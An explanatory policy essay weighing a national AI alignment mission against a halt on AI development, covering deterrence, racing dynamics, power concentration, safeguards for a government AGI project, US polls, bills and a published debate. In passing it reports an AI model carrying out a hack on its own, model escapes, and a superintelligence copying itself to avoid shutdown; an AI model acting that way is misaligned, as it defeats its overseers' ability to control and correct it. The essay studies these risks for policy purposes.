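Nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Putting one underground would take several extra years and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it wouldn't stop hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect a standoff in which nobody dares to race for dominance. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each kind of attack means, and letting rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous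 project from an ordinary AI service. Countries could use the standoff to develop better verification.

The theory is a warning against a project like the commission's, but it isn't an argument for a treaty to halt AI. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss voluntary moratoriums because armies want the abilities that would trigger one, and because neither side could check what the other was doing in secret.

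Rendall and colleagues doubt that sabotage would work this reliably. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and it is hard to imagine China or America bombing a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. The researchers think an attack becomes much more plausible if one country can see that the other's AI has begun improving itself very quickly.

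Secret sabotage also has a weakness as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so a saboteur can pass off the damage as bad luck. But a developer who blames bad luck will try again. The threat has to be obvious to deter anyone, but obvious attacks are the most likely to start a war.

### Why racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want to race. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

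If both are true, China has reason to attack an American project before it is finished. America could avoid this in only three cases. China might not have realised what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no reason to race it. America might keep the project secret, but it would be too big to hide. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close to leave America much time for safety. If China can steal the research, America gets no lead, but if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

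If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be more likely. Other countries could keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually, so a decisive advantage probably requires extremely fast improvement. Developers would then have the least time to find new ways to control the AI.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries should prefer restraint if each trusts the other, as in the stag hunt described earlier. Without that trust, a country may choose to build. In one of their examples, America sees a 10% chance that a superintelligence it built would escape its control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. America considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10% would make holding back the better choice.

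This is a good argument against racing for military dominance. It applies less to people who want to lead for economic reasons, or who expect AI to spread gradually, because they don't share its first assumption.

### What an alignment mission would look like from Beijing

A mission that only did alignment research would give China less to fear than a superintelligence project would, but it might not reassure China. China has reason to fear an American superintelligence whether or not America can control it. Alignment research makes loss of control less likely, but it also makes it more likely that America will have a superintelligence it can control, especially if America keeps the results secret and continues building more capable AI.

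Calling a national mission on alignment a Manhattan Project wouldn't help to avoid a race. The original project was a secret effort to build a weapon before an enemy did, so a foreign government could reasonably take the name literally. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that people have compared AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons has won out. In February 2025 America's energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy, and that the government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

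People disagree about whether China is already racing. Harris and Harris say it is, citing a Chinese plan to invest $275 billion in AI infrastructure and reports that the AI company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports. The $275 billion figure adjusts for lower prices in China. At the ordinary exchange rate they give, the plan is worth about $137 billion, and low Chinese wages don't make chips cheaper. Rendall and colleagues find little sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They think the story of a race comes mostly from Americans, some of whom have a commercial interest in it. A secret Chinese programme would be hard to rule out, but large investment in AI isn't evidence of a race to superintelligence. If Rendall and colleagues are right, an American project that looked like a bid for dominance could prompt China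 to start racing.

### Aligned to whom?

If the people an AI is aligned to intend to seize power, it helps them.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also give its controllers a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, making a coup much easier. Harris and Harris, who favour a strong American lead, also worry that an official appointed for four years to run the project could end up with more power than any leader in history. The need for secrecy makes this worse, because it limits how many people can take part in decisions.

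One response is to build AI that refuses illegal orders, as people expect soldiers to. But somebody has to decide which orders it should refuse, and an AI that can refuse its operators might also refuse to let them correct a mistake. Harris and Harris suggest borrowing from the control of nuclear weapons by requiring several people to approve major decisions and regularly checking that nobody has been bribed or threatened.

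Nuclear weapons aren't an entirely encouraging precedent. Gibbons points out that the American president alone can order a nuclear launch, although polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with this and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. She sees the same problem in AI companies, where a chief executive can release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The comparison is limited, because no government has ever made a nuclear weapon available to the public, and a nuclear launch does its damage directly, while a released model does most of its damage through the people who misuse it.

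Her point about chief executives matters for a mission because leaving AI to companies concentrates power too. A government at least has courts, elections and a legislature, which would be an advantage if they could still restrain whoever controlled the AI. Katzke and Futerman doubt that they could.

Some advocates of a halt think people should put the question aside for now. In *Aligned to whom?*, part of an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's leaders say the question is moot because nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal. They also call it a trap, because leaders who expect a superintelligence to obey its owner will race to get one. MIRI's leaders think it would kill its owner too. People with different values can still agree that they don't want to die.

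One proposed answer for later is coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what all living people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes converged. Governments would probably argue about the details for years.

Putting off the question of who should control an aligned superintelligence makes sense for a halt, which doesn't need an answer until it is about to end. It makes much less sense for a mission, whose purpose is to give people the ability to align a superintelligence, an ability MIRI's leaders say people lack. If a mission succeeded before anyone had agreed on an answer, control would go to whoever happened to have the superintelligence.

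### Publishing, separating and sharing the work

Publishing the results would do the most to reassure a rival and would also reduce the danger from misaligned foreign systems. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation.

Some alignment methods make AI more capable, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful. Publishing alignment research also helps dictators get obedient AI. A mission could publish most of its work and hold back methods that mainly increase capabilities, though officials would be tempted to put every useful result in that category.

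A second safeguard is to separate alignment research from capabilities research. Congress could forbid the mission from training any model more capable than those that companies already have, and let outsiders check how it uses its computers. The mission would then depend on companies for access to their newest models. Such a law also wouldn't stop a president from starting a separate race. The Defense Production Act may let the government take over so much computing power that companies could no longer train frontier models, although lawyers disagree about whether the government could do this without Congress.

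International membership would make it harder for one country to keep the benefits to itself. Under proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, several countries would develop advanced AI together. Hendrycks and colleagues say policymakers have shown less interest in this than in a national project. Rendall and colleagues expect it to face the obstacles that have long hindered plans for international control of atomic energy. They think joint safety research might succeed even if the more ambitious plans fail, and would start by inviting Chinese experts to existing meetings on AI safety.

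In 2025 Harris and Harris wrote that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. Their report looks less decisive now, because by November 2026 the American and Chinese governments were moving forward with a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency channel for reporting incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). American officials could use the dialogue to explain a mission's purpose and offer to share its results, though neither the dialogue nor the channel is a joint research programme.

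### Safeguards for a project that builds AGI

A government might decide to build AGI anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should, but asks how to make such a project less dangerous. The project's three priorities would be to keep assessing how hard alignment is, to keep open the option of giving up the race, and to plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. Racers tend to neglect the third. The first country to build AGI would have to use its advantage without violence, without taking away its rivals' sovereignty and without provoking an attack. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks this may be impossible, and that if it is, the project should turn to diplomacy.

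The proposal has seven safety features:

| Feature | What it involves | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports, an emergency channel and protection for dissenters | Leaders don't hear about problems |
| Pause protocols | Staff or leaders can stop the work, and each new stage needs evidence that it is safe | The race overrides safety |
| Board oversight | Technical experts have legal power to block new models | A few people decide everything |
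| Audit and risk monitoring | A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Managers play down the risks |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals and plan for attacks, theft and power grabs | Conflict or a coup |
| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check international agreements | Rivals can't trust one another |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI researchers may do, and some of them work on safety | AI improves too fast to control |

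Some of these have useful precedents. Technical staff would have to report every time they increased a model's effective computing power by a set factor. Effective computing power takes into account better algorithms as well as more chips. For their own tests, OpenAI has used a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. If effective computing power grew a hundredfold, a factor of two would require six reports, but a factor of six would require only two. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

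The weak point is that the government trying to win the race would also be responsible for slowing down. A board can block a dangerous model only if the president can't replace its members at will, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal authority. The quick firing of CAISI's director in April 2026 suggests that officials have little independence without such authority. Even a well-protected board might hesitate to stop the project if intelligence agencies said that China was a month behind. The geopolitics division and the verification project could then matter more than the board, because they would give the president an alternative to continuing.

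## Which can be enacted, and whether the two compete

These safeguards matter only if a government starts a project. As of December 2026, the United States isn't close to either starting a national alignment mission or halting AI development. Most Americans want more restraint on AI than Congress has been willing to impose, and the measures that have advanced furthest there are small and mostly voluntary.

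### What Americans tell pollsters

The best-known poll on superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, which released the results with the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. According to Hardin, who wrote the institute's announcement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported unregulated development. The announcement doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions, which is a drawback because the institute campaigns for a prohibition.

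The 64% combines two groups, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Thirty percent of adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while another 34% would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only the first group clearly supports a permanent ban. The second wants the control and safety that a mission is meant to deliver, and could consistently support both a mission and a temporary halt.

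Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the poll by saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% are everyone who didn't choose unregulated development, and a country can regulate development and still race.

A year later, a poll unconnected to any campaign found similar unease. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, conducted from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The 64% in the earlier poll was for a different question. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of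 Republicans.

About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half about competing with China, President Trump's main reason for not slowing AI development.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported earlier that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models harming people on their own. This sounds more like support for pacing than for a halt, but it doesn't contradict the institute's result, because someone can want ordinary AI to keep improving and still want a ban on superintelligence.

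Neither the AP-NORC results nor the institute's announcement covers public spending on alignment research. The closest figure comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 72% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority, but these researchers aren't the public and weren't asked to pay for it. A voter who wants AI under human control might support either a mission or a halt.

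A useful poll would tell people the drawbacks of both a mission and a halt. Support for an expensive programme often falls when the pollster mentions taxes, and an Apollo-sized mission would cost about $290 per American each year. A halt might deprive people of new medicines and faster growth. Most people have probably never thought about this choice, so their answers would depend heavily on the wording.

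Katja Grace complains that some people worried about AI treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god", whose involvement could lead to almost anything. She thinks involving the public isn't very dangerous. The polls partly support her, since most people's stated preferences are fairly moderate. But many people care at least as much about jobs as about losing control of AI, and a breakthrough in alignment wouldn't address the worry about jobs.

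### Congress and the shutdown bill

By mid-September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven days later, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers could agree on little. Neither party has much reason to think AI is a winning issue for it. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better.

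The Sanders bill would go furthest, but another House bill is narrower and might attract more support. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes this July proposal to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models. The bill's sponsors were responding to a hack that an OpenAI model carried out on its own.

A power to stop individual models would let the rest of frontier development continue. Officials would also need to know which models were dangerous, so the power's usefulness would depend on the quality of the government's testing. It could be valuable against models like today's, whose escapes people have so far survived. It would probably come too late against a superintelligence, which might be impossible to shut down once it had copied itself to other computers.

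Any of these bills that haven't become law when a new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. If the president vetoes a bill, it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

### President Trump and the Super Intelligence Force

In 2025 the Trump administration was openly dismissive of warnings about AI. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about the risks.

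Trump's remarks have moved back and forth since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He has become more willing to admit that AI has risks, but he hasn't endorsed a slowdown. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

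Between these remarks, Trump set up a task force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he announced it on October 4, the week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the groups it will consult include religious organisations, consumers and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

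The force has 120 days, so its report should arrive in February 2027. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force has already told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A task force can't pass laws or budgets, but its report could give the president a reason to change his position or an excuse to keep it.

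Judging by its leaders, the force looks better equipped to prepare for a slowdown, or even a halt, than to design an alignment mission. Intelligence agencies would have to watch Chinese labs under any agreement to slow down, and the Federal Trade Commission helps enforce antitrust law, which is an obstacle to rival companies agreeing to slow down together. Neither runs large research programmes. Trump, however, has shown no sign of wanting to slow or halt development.

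### What has sponsors, votes or money

| Element | Support in the United States by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Parts of a mission** | |
| Testing models | Up to $10 million for CAISI, and a unanimous House committee vote to authorise $20 million a year |
| Computing power for researchers | A pilot scheme and a 29–0 House committee vote, but for AI research of all kinds |
| Research on interpretability and control | A recommendation in the AI Action Plan, without a budget |
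| An Apollo-sized alignment programme | No money and no prominent sponsor |
| **Parts of a halt, or of pacing** | |
| Power to shut down dangerous models | A House bill |
| A pause on large training runs and a ban on superintelligence | The bill from Sanders and Casar |
| A waiting period before new models do AI research | Dario Amodei's outline of a law |
| Verification with China | An official dialogue and an emergency channel, but no agreement on limits |
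| A ban on dangerous research | No prominent sponsor |

The two measures with committee votes require almost nothing of AI companies. CAISI's testing would be voluntary, and the computing scheme gives researchers a resource. This makes the measures easy to support, so the votes are poor evidence that Congress would pass a law the companies disliked.

A modest mission is probably the easiest thing on either list to enact. Members of Congress could add alignment grants to the CAISI bill. A fund the size of Britain's would cost about $35 million, less than 1% of the $5 billion promised to the Genesis Mission. A mission also fits Trump's wish to stay ahead of China, if its supporters present it the way Judd Rosenblatt does.

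Westover thought even a very large programme would be fairly easy to pursue, because politicians were already discussing a Manhattan Project for AI. But that proposal was about beating China, so calling a bill a Manhattan Project might help it pass without making it about alignment.

Comparing the small parts of a mission that already exist with a full worldwide halt makes the mission look more realistic. An Apollo-sized mission has even less support in Congress than the Sanders bill, which at least has sponsors. AI Impacts made a similar complaint that the AI safety community responds to the enormous difficulty of alignment by embracing huge efforts, but often treats the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason not to try.

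### How they could get in each other's way

Alignment research and campaigns to slow AI down compete directly for charitable donations, but much less for public money. A halt would require inspectors and perhaps a new department, but most of the losses would fall on companies and on people who would have benefited from better AI. Congress could fund a mission and pass a halt without either taking much money from the other.

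Talented people are harder to share. Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that people worried about AI should accept alignment jobs at the leading companies, because otherwise the jobs will go to equally able people who care less about extinction. One commenter, RationalElf, pointed out that this argument can support the opposite conclusion, since a worried researcher whom companies can easily replace is free to work elsewhere. RationalElf believes that some alignment jobs do go unfilled or to weaker candidates, but that outside groups like METR are also short of people and probably reduce the risk more per person.

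Halberstadt replied that a replacement might be just as skilled but would work on whatever helped the company release its current model. A mission could ease this problem by funding jobs outside the companies, where researchers would have more freedom to work on what they thought mattered. But the mission would also compete for the few engineers who could build verification systems for a halt.

Attention may be even scarcer. In *Seth Herd's Shortform*, an alignment researcher describes some people who think catastrophe is about 99% likely and want to shut everything down, and others who have studied the problem for years and think the risk is much lower. He worries that their efforts to persuade outsiders will largely cancel out. A senator who hears from one expert that alignment is hopeless and from another that it needs $100 billion may do nothing until the experts agree.

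Campaigning for a ban can also drive away allies, as Reid Hoffman complained after the 2023 letter. Alexander says a global pause needs public awareness, educated politicians and working verification, while his last-minute plan needs companies that take alignment seriously, have a large lead and employ good alignment teams. Most of these requirements are compatible, but urging every worried employee to resign would weaken the alignment teams. Alexander objects that people are giving up a workable fallback for little or no increase in the chance of a global pause.

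A national mission avoids part of this conflict because it doesn't need any particular company to stay ahead. Mowshowitz, who criticized most of Alexander's essay, noted that they both support a global pause and that their practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

### A mission as an excuse

The most worrying way a mission might conflict with a halt is by making people comfortable with continuing to build AI. Vitalik Buterin writes that when people learn that developers sincerely fear their own technology and carry on at full speed, a natural reaction is to ask whether this is "some kind of death cult". Developers and politicians can answer that question by pointing to a well-funded alignment programme, whether or not the research is working.

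Some people make the same objection to much of today's alignment research. As Halberstadt summarises it, companies have to align a model well enough to release it, so better methods for current models speed the companies up. If those methods fail on superintelligence, the research will have made nobody safer and will have prevented some of the smaller disasters that might have persuaded people to stop.

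Such warnings seem to affect politics. The House shutdown bill followed an AI's hack, and the heads of several labs endorsed a slowdown after a summer of similar incidents. But neither the hacks nor Coxon's resignation had produced a halt by December. It would therefore be reckless to leave models misaligned in the hope that the next incident would be bad enough to produce a halt but small enough to survive. Requiring companies to report incidents, as the Super Intelligence Force has started to do, is a safer way to keep the evidence visible.

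Halberstadt also summarizes the opposing view, that researchers are learning things that might help align superintelligence. On this view, their methods may at least let people safely use AI that is a generation or two more advanced, and that AI could speed up alignment research. Whether this is true depends on how well methods carry over from weaker models to stronger ones, which nobody knows yet.

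Nobody seems to have much evidence on whether a national alignment programme would become an excuse not to halt AI development, but part of this would be cheap to test. A pollster could tell half of the respondents about a large government alignment programme, then ask everyone whether they supported a halt. If support was much lower among those told about the programme, advocates of a halt would have good reason to insist that Congress pass both together.

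### Why each makes the other more useful

Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and superintelligence is five years away. Together they will do 5,000 years of work. Hiring another 1,000 people adds 5,000 years of work, and so does a five-year halt. Doing both adds 15,000, because the new researchers also work during the halt.

The same reasoning suggests that one person can sometimes do more for alignment by slowing AI down than by doing research. For example, if each researcher contributes five years of work, someone who delayed superintelligence by two days would contribute slightly more, because 1,000 researchers would gain about five and a half years in total. Few people can expect to cause even that much delay, and the extra time helps only if there are researchers to use it.

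Years of work aren't interchangeable, since some steps have to wait for others, but this strengthens the case for combining the policies. In the earlier example with superintelligence three years away, having ten times as many researchers shortened the halt needed from seven years to about 19 months. A halt that relies on limiting chips is unlikely to last seven years but could well last 19 months.

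A mission could also make it possible to end a halt. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe, and scientists can't reach that consensus unless someone does the experiments. Without that research, a halt either continues indefinitely or ends because politicians lose patience.

How well a mission and a halt fit together depends on the details. A mission's results wouldn't affect when the pause in the Sanders bill ended, unless Congress changed the condition for ending it, and the MIRI treaty would restrict which new training methods a mission could try. By contrast, Irving's proposed company pause would move people from capabilities research to alignment, so the pause itself would increase alignment research. A government could require something similar during a national halt, and it would then need to hire fewer new researchers.

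### The exchange between Herd and cousin_it

Seth Herd and a writer known as cousin_it debated this question in November 2026, from the point of view of people deciding where to put their own money and effort. They exchanged statements in private and revised them in response to each other until both agreed to stop. They published only the final pair, so readers can't see exactly where each started. They write that each convinced the other on many points, unlike in their previous debate, which was about the risks of making powerful AI obey one person or a few.

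Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a joking summary by an AI model, describes the two positions without attributing them. One, which matches the opening of cousin_it's statement, is that people undervalue activism to slow AI down, and that donors should shift some money towards it because AI labs move faster than society can respond. The example given is Ralph Nader, who made cars safer without working on car technology.

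Ralph Nader's campaign helped produce America's first national car safety law in 1966, but engineers had already invented the seat belts that the government then required. Nobody has an equivalent safeguard for superintelligence, so the example supports having both campaigners and engineers more than it supports moving money from one to the other.

The other position, presumably Herd's, is that the answer depends on the project. Donors can't judge whether a particular project is worth funding from broad arguments for alignment or for slowing down, so this side offers simple mathematical models and a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own estimates. This is a sensible way to compare two grants, but the result can be no better than the estimates, and there is little data for most of them.

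The exchange also covers the worry that alignment work can do harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. It likens refusing to do the work so that warning incidents happen, then rushing to do it at the last minute, to "playing chicken with the headlights out". It suggests a middle course on resignations, since only optimists would remain if everyone who was worried left. Ideally, fewer than 5% of the labs' alignment staff would quit loudly, along with a larger share of their capabilities staff.

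That advice would satisfy neither Alexander's opponents, who want far more resignations, nor companies that want none. The 5% looks like a judgement rather than a calculation, but the reasoning behind it is sound. The first few resignations probably attract most of the attention, while every resignation takes a worried person out of the company.

By the end, both writers wanted people to work on alignment and on slowing AI down. They still seem to disagree about whether activism in general deserves more money now or donors should judge each project separately. The top priority for Herd's side is finding out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems. A good answer would also help a government decide how much to spend on a mission and how long a halt should last.
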